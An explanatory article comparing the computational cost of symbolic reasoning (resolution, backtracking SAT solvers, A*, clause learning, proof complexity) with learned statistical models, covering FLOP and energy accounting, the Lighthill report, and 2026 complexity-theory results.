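# The computational cost of symbolic reasoning and of learned statistical models

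## The two kinds of computation and how their costs are counted

A symbolic reasoner does its work when a question arrives, applying explicit rules one after another in search of a sequence that leads to a solution. A learned statistical model does most of its work earlier, when a training procedure adjusts numerical parameters until they fit a large set of examples. Answering a new question then takes a fairly predictable amount of arithmetic. Researchers have argued about the merits of the two approaches for decades. The British Lighthill report of 1973 criticized AI programs because the computation their searches required grew explosively. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods able to use more computing power keep outperforming hand-built knowledge. The computation each approach requires is hard to compare because it happens at different times and is measured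 in different units, and the results also differ.

### Symbolic reasoning

A symbolic reasoner needs a formal language for its statements, rules for deriving new statements from old ones, and a procedure for choosing which rule to apply next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) gives a small example, in which a program must prove that something is R given that everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R. The program assumes that nothing is R and looks for a contradiction. Its only rule is resolution, which combines two clauses (statements of the form "this or that") into a new one. For example, from "p or q" and "not q, or r" it derives "p or r". A brute-force procedure that repeatedly combines every available pair of clauses and adds the results reaches the contradiction at line 21. A procedure that always builds on its latest result reaches it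 at line 8. Four lines in each derivation are the starting statements, so the first procedure makes 17 inferences and the second makes 4.

Both runs use the same statements and the same rule. Robert Kowalski's *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979) draws the general distinction between an algorithm's logic, which determines its meaning, and its control, the strategy for using that logic, which affects only its efficiency.

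Soundness and completeness make such methods attractive despite the computation they require. A sound method gives only correct answers, and a complete one finds an answer whenever one exists. Resolution is sound, and it is complete in the sense that some sequence of resolution steps reaches the contradiction whenever the conclusion follows. Completeness does not limit how long this takes, and a program can run out of time or memory first. Kowalski's division also does not hold perfectly in practice, since some strategies save work by discarding statements that the proof turns out to need, and designers sometimes accept that loss of completeness for speed.

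### Learned models

A learned statistical model uses numbers where a symbolic reasoner uses rules. For example, a fitting procedure might take the floor areas and rents of a thousand flats and find the straight line that passes closest to them all, such as rent = 12 × area + 300. Estimating the rent of a new 50-square-metre flat then takes one multiplication and one addition, which give 900. The same arithmetic would produce a rent for a houseboat just as quickly, with no indication that the data contained no houseboats.

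A neural network is a much larger model of the same sort. It has layers of nodes joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights. A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (a token is a short word or part of one) and produces the next token. Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this design step by step. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers, where a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. The last layer produces a new token. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text, using the same weights.

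### Searching in text

One pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computations can build on one another. *Chain of thought*, the practice of letting the model write intermediate steps before its answer, raises this limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the intuition that T written steps can raise the number of serial computations beyond the bound set by the network's depth, up to T. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the exact results. An idealised transformer whose number of written steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input can decide precisely the problems that an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial time. This is a theorem about what some choice of weights could do, and training may not find those weights.

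The written steps can themselves be a search. In the number game Countdown, the player must combine given numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through an example with the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10; these make 13 or 7, both wrong. It backtracks and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6; these make 11 or 1, also wrong. It backtracks again and tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5, and 5 + 5 = 10. A language model can generate this whole search, including the dead ends, as plain text, token by token.

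Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a small language model on half a million Countdown searches of this kind, only 57% of which had found a solution. The model solved 51% of new problems with four input numbers, while the same network trained only on optimal solutions solved 26%. With five input numbers, a written search could reach 60,000 tokens.

Later general-purpose models write out explorations without such a script, though it is less clear how they use them. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models, mostly from 2025, play four-in-a-row against each other, and reconstructed the moves that 14 of them considered in 9,696 reasoning traces. Models that searched more won more, but on average they looked fewer than two moves ahead, compared with four to six for human players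 in earlier research. The models wrote out deeper lines but mostly failed to act on them. A formula that scored only the positions one move away predicted their choices better than a formula that used the whole tree. Models can also search without showing it in the text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) decoded the internal states of a model that reasons without words, and found that it switched away from a tentative answer on 32% of questions.

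A written search is not guaranteed to find its target. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) compares a systematic search of a two-way branching tree, which is certain to find its target eventually, with a search that occasionally omits a branch. Suppose the second search drops one of the two branches, chosen at random, at one decision in ten. A single target then has a 95% chance of remaining reachable at each level, so the search finds it about 60% of the time in a tree ten levels deep and about 21% of the time in a tree thirty levels deep.

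The important distinction for computational cost is between explicit search and learned prediction, though many systems do both. The chess program Stockfish, an example in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), combines a neural network with a search tree of legal moves.

### Growth rates, worst cases and typical cases

Running times in seconds become outdated as hardware changes, so computer scientists study how the number of steps grows with problem size. Problem size is the length of the problem's description, or a count that grows with it, such as the number of variables. The table compares three growth rates, where n is the problem size.

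| Growth in steps | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 80 | Reach of a machine ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (n) | 20 | 40 | 80 | problems 10 times as large |
| Polynomial (here n³) | 8,000 | 64,000 | 512,000 | problems about 2.2 times as large |
| Exponential (here 2ⁿ) | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 3 added to n |

At a billion steps a second, the cubic method solves the size-80 problem in half a millisecond, while the exponential one takes about 38 million years. Faster hardware barely helps the exponential method. In an example from ChalmersGU Data Structure Courses' *Growth rates*, a program with 2ⁿ growth that handles size 1,000 in an hour handles only size 1,003 in the same time on a machine ten times faster.

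Growth rates leave out constant factors, which can determine which method needs less computation at small sizes. Between n = 2 and n = 9, the exponential method in the table needs less. It also matters whether a growth rate describes one algorithm or the problem itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts Alan Cobham's 1965 argument that some functions are intrinsically harder to compute than others. That claim is much stronger than the claim that a particular program is slow, and much harder to prove.

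Cost also varies among problems of the same size. The Countdown search above backtracked twice, but it could have finished in two operations if it had started with 2 + 3. The *worst case* is the largest cost over all inputs of a given size. The *typical case* is the average or median cost over some collection of inputs, and it means little unless that collection is stated. This is one reason theorists often use the worst case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* describe as frequently the more reliable measure of difficulty. The worst case may be less useful to people who have only easy inputs.

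### The units

People who build search programs usually measure computation in *search nodes* or processor time. A search node is a position the program visits in its search tree, the branching set of all sequences of steps it could try. People who build neural networks count *floating-point operations*, which are single multiplications or additions of numbers. Training compute is the number of operations used once to fit the parameters, and inference compute is the number used on each query afterwards.

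As a rule of thumb, a language model takes about 2 operations per parameter to read or write a token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about 4 more operations per parameter for each token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) therefore estimates training at about 6 operations per parameter per token. At that rate, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations. A 5,000-token answer from the same model takes 10¹⁴, so training takes as many operations as six billion such answers.

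The rule has exceptions that have grown more important since 2020. It holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters at a time, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only those. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts, adds the cost of generating them: by the accounting in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), one common method needs two extra forward passes, which brings the total to about 10 operations per parameter for each generated token. Long texts strain the rule as well. Kaplan and colleagues' full formula for one token is

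2N + 2 × L × n × d

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, n here the number of tokens in the context and d the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token. They dropped the second term because their contexts were only 1,024 tokens long. But N is roughly 12 × L × d², so the two terms are equal when n reaches 12d. For d = 4,096 that is about 49,000 tokens, fewer than the longest Countdown searches needed.

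The number of operations a model performs does not reliably predict how long it takes to run. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared three transformer designs by parameter count, number of operations and speed, and their ranking changed with the measure. A design that reuses the same weights in every layer has few parameters but still performs many operations. A network with most of its weights set to zero can skip most of the arithmetic but may run only slightly faster, because current chips take longer to fetch numbers from memory than to multiply them.

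Tokens are no better as a stand-in for energy. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, metered 86 models and found that token counts put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order. Two models with nearly identical counts differed 23-fold in energy. Even for a single model the exchange rate moves:

- *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that doubling the reasoning tokens of one small model multiplies its energy by 3.35.
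- In the measurements of *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), 75% more tokens cost almost exactly 75% more energy.
- Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), estimate 0.31 watt-hours for an ordinary query. By the figures that Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, quotes from their work, going from 300 to 5,000 output tokens, nearly 17 times as many, raises this about 13 times.

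Serving conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. Many requests normally share a chip, but long outputs take up memory, so fewer requests fit. What the measurement includes also matters. Yang and Armour measured only the graphics processors' energy use, and they cite production figures from Google in which total serving energy is about 1.7 times that of the active chips.

The conversion between search nodes and tokens is the least reliable. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave Go problems to language models and to two search programs, which they allowed 200 visits per problem. On the easy problems, one model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote roughly 1,200 tokens per position in its reconstructed search tree. Bai and colleagues warn against treating visits and tokens as equivalent. Even a visit takes a different amount of computation in each search program, because only one uses a neural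 network. Everything can be compared by price, but prices also depend on the provider's margin, how busy the machines are and the year.

### Four quantities to keep apart

A cost comparison can refer to the work done once, before a system answers any questions. For a learned model, this is mainly training compute. Symbolic systems also require such work, much of it human labour. The Cyc project, for example, began writing down common-sense facts and rules in 1984 and now has more than 25 million of them.

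The cost per query is counted separately from the up-front cost, and it matters more as the number of queries grows. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference accounts for 80–90% of machine-learning work. Those estimates predate models that write long chains of thought. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that responses to problem-solving tasks use on average 25 times as much energy as conversational ones.

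Computation can also grow with problem size. A network that answers in one pass uses about the same amount of computation on an easy question as on a hard one of equal length, but it is less accurate on the hard one. When the network reasons in text, the computation it uses can also increase with difficulty, as it does in explicit search.

Finally, the two methods differ in the reliability of their answers. A sound solver that runs out of time returns nothing, so the user knows it failed, whereas a learned model that fails usually returns an answer, which the user may not notice is wrong. Measuring energy per correct answer partly accounts for this difference. Yang and Armour did this for models scoring above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and found a range of 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. This measure includes the electricity used to produce wrong answers but not the consequences of relying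 on them.

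## Why exhaustive search grows exponentially

A complete solver may have to try every possibility, and the number of possibilities usually multiplies with each step. In a puzzle that offers three moves at every turn, one move leads to 3 positions, two moves lead to 9, and twenty moves lead to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. In general, a search tree with branching factor b has bᵈ positions at depth d. In the puzzle, all the levels before the twentieth together hold only about half as many positions as the twentieth, so searching one move deeper roughly triples the work.

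The same arithmetic applies to satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Each variable has two possible values, so a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments.

| Variables | Assignments | Time at a billion assignments a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 × 10⁹ | about 1 second |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |
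| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

Even a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more variables in the same time.

### Backtracking

A program can search exhaustively without writing out every assignment. A backtracking program sets one variable at a time, abandons a partial assignment as soon as it makes the formula false, and returns to its last guess. The classic version for SAT is the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland procedure, which works on a list of clauses that must all be true. When only one item in a clause can still make it true, the procedure sets that item to true. When a variable appears only with "not", or only without it, the procedure gives it the value that suits every clause it appears in. Otherwise it guesses. Take these five clauses:

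1. p or q
2. not p, or r
3. not r, or s
4. not p, or not s
5. not q, or not r

Every clause has two items and every variable appears both with and without "not", so the program has to guess. It tries p = true. Clause 2 then requires r to be true, and clause 3 requires s to be true. But clause 4 does not allow p and s to be true together, so this one guess rules out the eight of the sixteen assignments in which p is true. The program backtracks and sets p = false. Clause 1 now requires q to be true, clause 5 requires r to be false, and all five clauses hold whatever the value of s.

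These shortcuts make the exponent smaller but usually leave the growth exponential. Suppose each guess settles three variables on average, counting the guessed variable and those whose values follow from it. A formula with n variables then needs about n/3 guesses along each branch, so the tree has about 2^(n/3) branches. At a billion branches a second, the program finishes a formula with 90 variables in a second, but one with 300 variables takes the same 40 trillion years as before.

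Backtracking can also repeat work. If a contradiction involves only the last few variables and thirty earlier guesses are irrelevant to it, the program may rediscover it under every combination of those guesses, about a billion times. Modern solvers avoid much of this by recording the cause of each contradiction. Even so, SAT is NP-complete, so no method can solve it in polynomial time on every input unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

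The first version of the procedure eliminated variables instead of guessing. Davis (2001) recounts in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* how he and Hilary Putnam developed it in the summer of 1958. To eliminate a variable p, it combined every clause containing p with every clause containing "not p" and then discarded the originals. If ten clauses contain p and ten contain "not p", this can turn 20 clauses into 100. When George Logemann and Donald Loveland tried to implement the procedure, the elimination rule used too much memory. They replaced it with guessing, which splits the problem into two smaller formulas, and used a tape drive to store the formulas they had not yet tested. This saved memory, but the number of formulas to test could still grow exponentially.

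### Theorem provers before resolution

Davis and Putnam wanted a satisfiability test as part of a program that would prove theorems in first-order logic, the logic of statements about "every" and "some". A statement such as "every parent of a parent is a grandparent" covers any number of particular cases, or instances. In 1930, Jacques Herbrand published a theorem that a set of such statements, once put into a standard form, is contradictory exactly when some finite collection of their instances is contradictory. A program can therefore, in principle, search for a contradiction by generating some instances, testing them as it would test a SAT formula, and generating more if it finds none.

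The number of instances grows even faster than bᵈ. Suppose the statements mention one object, a, and one operation, g, that combines two objects into a third. The first round adds g(a, a), and each later round applies g to every pair of expressions formed so far, which roughly squares their number. There are 26 expressions after three rounds, 677 after four and 458,330 after five. A statement with three variables then has almost 10¹⁷ instances.

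A second difficulty with Paul Gilmore's 1960 program was that it tested its instances by expanding them into a list of alternatives. Twenty clauses of three items each expand into 3²⁰ alternatives, the same 3.5 billion as in the puzzle. The program ran for 21 minutes on one example without an answer, while the Davis-Putnam method took 30 minutes by hand. Davis recalls that such failures led him and Putnam to think testing large formulas was the main obstacle, which he later called rather naive. Even with a fast test, the program could not prove anything very interesting, because it generated so many irrelevant instances.

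### Resolution and its intermediate clauses

Dag Prawitz had proposed in 1960 that a program should form instances only when it needs them. Robinson, in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), built this idea into resolution, the rule that cancels an item in one clause against its negation in another. Robinson's version first applies *unification*, a procedure that finds the most general way of filling in variables so that two expressions match. Suppose a program must prove that Ada is Cleo's grandparent. It starts with a rule, two facts and the negation of the conclusion:

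1. not Parent(x, y), or not Parent(y, z), or Grandparent(x, z)
2. Parent(Ada, Ben)
3. Parent(Ben, Cleo)
4. not Grandparent(Ada, Cleo)

Clauses 1 and 4 match if x is Ada and z is Cleo. Cancelling the grandparent items leaves "not Parent(Ada, y), or not Parent(y, Cleo)". This clause matches clause 2 if y is Ben, which leaves "not Parent(Ben, Cleo)". That contradicts clause 3, so the proof is complete after three steps. With a hundred people, clause 1 alone would have a million instances, but the same three steps would be enough.

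Robinson gave an example with only two clauses in which resolution finds the contradiction in one step. A program that generates instances level by level would have to reach a level with about 10⁶⁴ expressions and 10²⁵⁶ instances to find it.

But a resolution program still has to choose which clauses to combine. Suppose the family database holds 150 parent facts. Each fact can cancel either of the two parent conditions in clause 1, which produces 300 new clauses, and clause 4 produces one more. If Ben is the only link between Ada and Cleo, only three of these 301 clauses can contribute to a proof. The next round starts with the original clauses plus these 301. In the worst case every pair of clauses combines, so a round that starts with k clauses adds about k²/2 new ones.

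Robinson called the direct use of his rule "very inefficient" and proposed ways to discard clauses safely. One deletes any clause that a more general clause already covers. Other strategies restrict which clauses may combine. The *set of support* strategy, which Larry Wos and colleagues introduced at about the same time, can require every step to use the negated conclusion or a clause derived from it. In the family example, this reduces the first round from 301 new clauses to one.

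Such restrictions helped, but harder problems still produced too many clauses. Davis writes that plain resolution could easily generate many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof. Huber (1972) gave a similar account in *The Role of Theorem Proving in Artificial Intelligence*, at the end of a US Navy project that had built a resolution program. He wrote that most of the clauses such programs generated were "irrelevant ballast", and that restrictions that preserved completeness were bringing diminishing gains. Huber did not think more memory would solve the problem, since nobody knew how to organise the search. He thought a program that solved 90% of a representative set of problems in reasonable time would be more useful than a complete one whose guarantee of finding a proof could not be met in practice.

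*History and Prospects for First-Order Automated Deduction* (Plaisted, 2015) compares a resolution program to a prolific but disorganised mathematician who fills notebooks with trivial deductions. It still dates the modern era of theorem proving to resolution and unification, which made it possible to prove significantly harder theorems.

### Estimating the distance to the goal

A program can do better if it has some indication of which branches are promising. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that provides one. The standard way to use a heuristic in a search for a shortest solution is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For each position n that it reaches, the program calculates

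f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves made so far and h(n) is an estimate of the number still needed. It always continues from the position with the lowest total. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, h can be the sum of each tile's distance from its proper place, counted in squares along rows and columns. A move shifts one tile by one square, so this sum never exceeds the number of moves still needed. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that when the estimate is never too high, the solution that A* returns is a shortest one.

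Researchers often express the saving as an *effective branching factor*, which is the branching factor of a regular tree with the same depth and number of positions as the program's search. Reducing it from 3 to 1.5 in a twenty-move puzzle shrinks the deepest level from about 3.5 billion positions to about 3,300.

How much of this saving remains on longer problems depends on the errors in the estimate. Suppose the shortest solution has d moves, and every wrong move takes the program one move further from the goal. After j wrong moves from the start, the true distance to the goal is d + j. With a perfect estimate, the moves already made plus the estimated moves remaining total d + 2j. This is more than d, the total along the shortest solution, so the program never pursues a wrong branch.

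If the estimate is always 6 moves too low, the total is d + 2j − 6. This stays below d for fewer than 3 wrong moves, however long the solution is, so the work grows only in proportion to d. If the estimate is 20% too low, the total is j + 0.8(d + j), which stays below d until j reaches d/9. The program therefore explores wrong branches more deeply as the solution gets longer. With a branching factor of 3, it explores roughly 3^(d/9) positions, or about 59,000 when the solution has 90 moves and 3.5 billion when it has 180. The heuristic still saves a vast amount of work, but the growth is exponential again. In practice the error also varies between positions, so a programmer cannot remove it by scaling up every estimate.

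### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI research. The council published his survey with several replies in 1973, in the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. One general cause of the field's disappointments, Lighthill wrote, was a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He meant that the number of ways to combine items in a knowledge base grows explosively with the size of the base. In theorem proving, he wrote, this growth rapidly cancelled the benefit of faster computers.

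Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he regarded them as stored human experience with a particular kind of problem. The best chess programs of the time played like experienced club amateurs, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written their formulas for scoring positions. He was impressed by Terry Winograd's program, which could hold a conversation about blocks on a table, but he expected the combinatorial explosion to keep it from being extended to a much wider subject. He concluded that AI would succeed in narrow areas where people supplied detailed knowledge. He also reported a general view among those who had studied the work that it was unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, highly general systems that could learn and handle a large knowledge base.

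The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and had developed heuristics in response. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, made the same point, though he admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general heuristics for theorem proving. They were right about the history, since Robinson's 1965 paper had already described the growth in instances as the major obstacle to efficiency. McCarthy also disputed Lighthill's account of chess. Experiments had shown that choosing which lines to examine mattered even more than the formula for scoring positions.

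The more important disagreement was over where a search could get its guidance. Sutherland thought nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go with large knowledge bases, and he called Lighthill's pessimism almost "an act of faith". But he conceded that no one could see how to make a program create its own heuristics. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, pointed to the theorem of Hart, Nilsson and Raphael as one general principle that researchers had found. It was a limited counterexample, because the theorem shows how to use an estimate of distance but not how to obtain one.

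Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, judged that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong, but had underestimated how much human knowledge and clever programming could reduce search. Lam's examples included XCON and a companion program, which the computer manufacturer DEC used to configure its machines. They had between 20,000 and 30,000 rules and dealt with more than 30,000 components. Going by Lighthill's argument, one might not have expected such a large knowledge base to be practical, though it covered the kind of narrow subject he had recommended. Lam also acknowledged the objection that Lighthill's forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because his advice had held back some of the research.

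General search methods later succeeded too. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, reports that the run took eight days and produced a fifteen-line proof. A year later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs had long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. At best it reduces bᵈ positions to about b^(d/2), so a program can look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

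Lighthill was most wrong about learning. He thought the combinatorial explosion would limit learned speech recognition to tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach". Learned models now routinely recognise handwriting and speech with large vocabularies. Programs can also learn heuristics from examples or from their own attempts, which Sutherland could not see how to achieve in 1972.

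## Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

Two years before the Lighthill report, Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto published a theorem showing how much a fast method for SAT would imply. The theorem concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a program can check a satisfying assignment by reading through the clauses once.

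The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), which is finding out whether any 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another. A program can verify a given group of 300 by checking 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

Cook proved in 1971 that a polynomial-time program can translate any problem in NP into a SAT formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is "yes". The formula describes a run of the program that checks the evidence. It has a variable for each bit of memory at each step, and its clauses require each step to follow from the one before and the run to end in success. The clauses leave the bits of the evidence free, so a solver that satisfies the formula has found the evidence. A problem in NP is *NP-complete*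 if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in this way. Researchers have since identified tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for all.

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm correctly decides every SAT formula in polynomial time. SAT might still take less than exponential time, because some growth rates, such as n^(log n), fall between polynomial and exponential. P ≠ NP also doesn't imply that most formulas are hard, or that the ones engineers write are. Fortnow points out that SAT solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. Conversely, even if P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithms for SAT could be too slow to use.

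The limit also applies to learned models. If P ≠ NP, no choice of weights would let the idealised transformer in Kolaitis and Sengupta's theorem decide every SAT formula in polynomially many written steps.

### P versus NP in 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had by then proved other famous conjectures. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set an unreleased model to work in September on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, including P versus NP, and it produced a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discusses that result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no result on P versus NP.

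The closest result to a proof that P ≠ NP came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. The proofs show that computing the permanent of a matrix with only additions and multiplications takes more than polynomially many of these operations. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his probability that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% after this result, and thought a proof might or might not follow soon. Fortnow expects none in his lifetime. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he wrote that researchers had no viable approach and could not even rule out a quadratic-time algorithm for SAT. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP anyway. Many people have failed to find a polynomial algorithm for SAT, and, more persuasively,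 such an algorithm would solve every other problem in NP too.

Aaronson's figure had been 97% until October, when a stronger conjecture fell. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three items. It says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core of its algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies' algorithms take

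2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, as Fortnow and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues report. The exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, but it does so extremely slowly. For a million variables it is about 967,000, even if the constant hidden in the O is only 1. The best earlier algorithms guarantee an exponent of about 386,000 at that size.

In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved the algorithm but still estimated that it would be faster than earlier ones only above 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in a computer's memory.

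The refutation therefore changes the theory much more than the practice. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these bounds survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker conjecture from 1990. Under that conjecture, no algorithm solves SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms also do not speed up every problem in NP. For example, translating a travelling-salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

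### Formulas without short proofs

A satisfying assignment is always short, but a proof that no such assignment exists can be very long. If the shortest resolution proof for some formula has 2⁵⁰ steps, a solver limited to resolution needs at least that many, however well it chooses them. Such lower bounds hold whether or not P equals NP.

The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that 11 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 10 holes. A formula can express the opposite claim with 110 variables, one for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to be in some hole, and 550 prevent any two pigeons from sharing one. A person can see the contradiction by counting, but resolution has no direct way to count. Armin Haken proved in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that resolution proofs of the principle grow exponentially with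 the number of pigeons.

Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi simplified Haken's argument in 1996. Suppose there are n pigeons and n − 1 holes, and consider only the arrangements that leave one pigeon out and give each of the others its own hole. In these arrangements, "pigeon 3 is not in hole 5" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole 5", so every clause can take a form without "not". The argument then has two parts:

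1. **Every proof contains a wide clause.** Give each clause a score, the smallest number of pigeons whose "is in some hole" clauses together imply it. The starting clauses score at most 1, the final contradiction scores n, and a resolution step can at most add two scores together. Some clause must therefore score between n/3 and 2n/3. Take a smallest group of pigeons that implies this clause. For each pigeon in the group, some arrangement leaves that pigeon out and makes the clause false. If it takes the hole of a pigeon outside the group, the clause becomes true, so the clause must include the pair that has just formed. Counting these pairs gives at least 2n²/9, a fixed share of all the pairs.
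2. **A short proof could not contain one.** Call a clause wide if it includes at least n²/10 pairs. Some pair appears in at least a tenth of the wide clauses. Putting that pigeon in that hole makes those clauses true, so they drop out, and what remains is a proof for a problem with one pigeon and one hole fewer. If the proof had fewer than 2^(n/20) clauses, about n/3 such placements would remove every wide clause. But the smaller problem is still large enough to need one, by the first part.

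The obstacle is specific to resolution. Cook showed in 1976 that pigeonhole proofs become polynomial in length if a program may introduce new variables as abbreviations. Pigeonhole proofs are also short in systems that treat clauses as inequalities and add them up. No one knows whether any system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula, and most researchers doubt that one does.

### Short proofs that are hard to find

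Even when a short proof exists, a solver may be unable to find it quickly. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in *Automating Resolution Is NP-Hard* (2019) that, unless P = NP, no program can find a resolution proof for every formula that has one in time polynomial in the length of the formula and of its shortest resolution proof.

Their argument turns any formula F into a second formula, R, which roughly encodes the claim that F has a resolution proof of contradiction of a certain length. If F has a satisfying assignment, R is false and has a short refutation. The last clause of the supposed proof is a contradiction, so the assignment makes it false. The assignment must then also make false at least one of the two clauses that produced it, and so on back to a clause of F, which is impossible because the assignment satisfies every clause of F.

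Atserias and Müller's construction turns a formula F into a formula R that has a short resolution refutation if F is satisfiable and no short one if F is unsatisfiable. A program that always found short refutations quickly would therefore decide SAT, because it would finish in time on R exactly when F was satisfiable. So no such program exists if P ≠ NP, and this would remain true even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false.

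### How a solver learns from its failures

Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in a program called GRASP in 1996. It extends backtracking by working out why each failure happened and recording the reason as a new clause. Take these eight clauses:

1. not b, or c
2. b, or not c
3. d, or e
4. not d, or e
5. not e, or f
6. not a, or not e, or g
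7. not f, or not g
8. a, or f

Suppose the solver first guesses a = true, which forces nothing. It then guesses b = true, and clause 1 forces c to be true. Its third guess is d = true. Clause 4 now forces e to be true, clause 5 forces f and clause 6 forces g. But clause 7 does not allow f and g to be true together.

To find the cause, the solver works backwards from clause 7. Clause 6 had forced g, so the solver combines clauses 6 and 7 by resolution and gets "not f, or not a, or not e". Clause 5 had forced f, so the solver combines this result with clause 5 and gets "not a, or not e". Only e now depends on the latest guess, so the solver stops and adds "not a, or not e" as clause 9.

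The guess about b played no part in the failure, so the solver returns directly to the point after its first guess and discards the values of b, c and d. Since a is true, clause 9 forces e to be false. Clause 3 then forces d to be true, which violates clause 4. Combining clauses 3 and 4 gives the clause "e", so e must be true whatever the solver guesses. With e true, clause 9 makes a false, clause 5 makes f true and clause 7 makes g false. d can take either value, and b and c must be equal.

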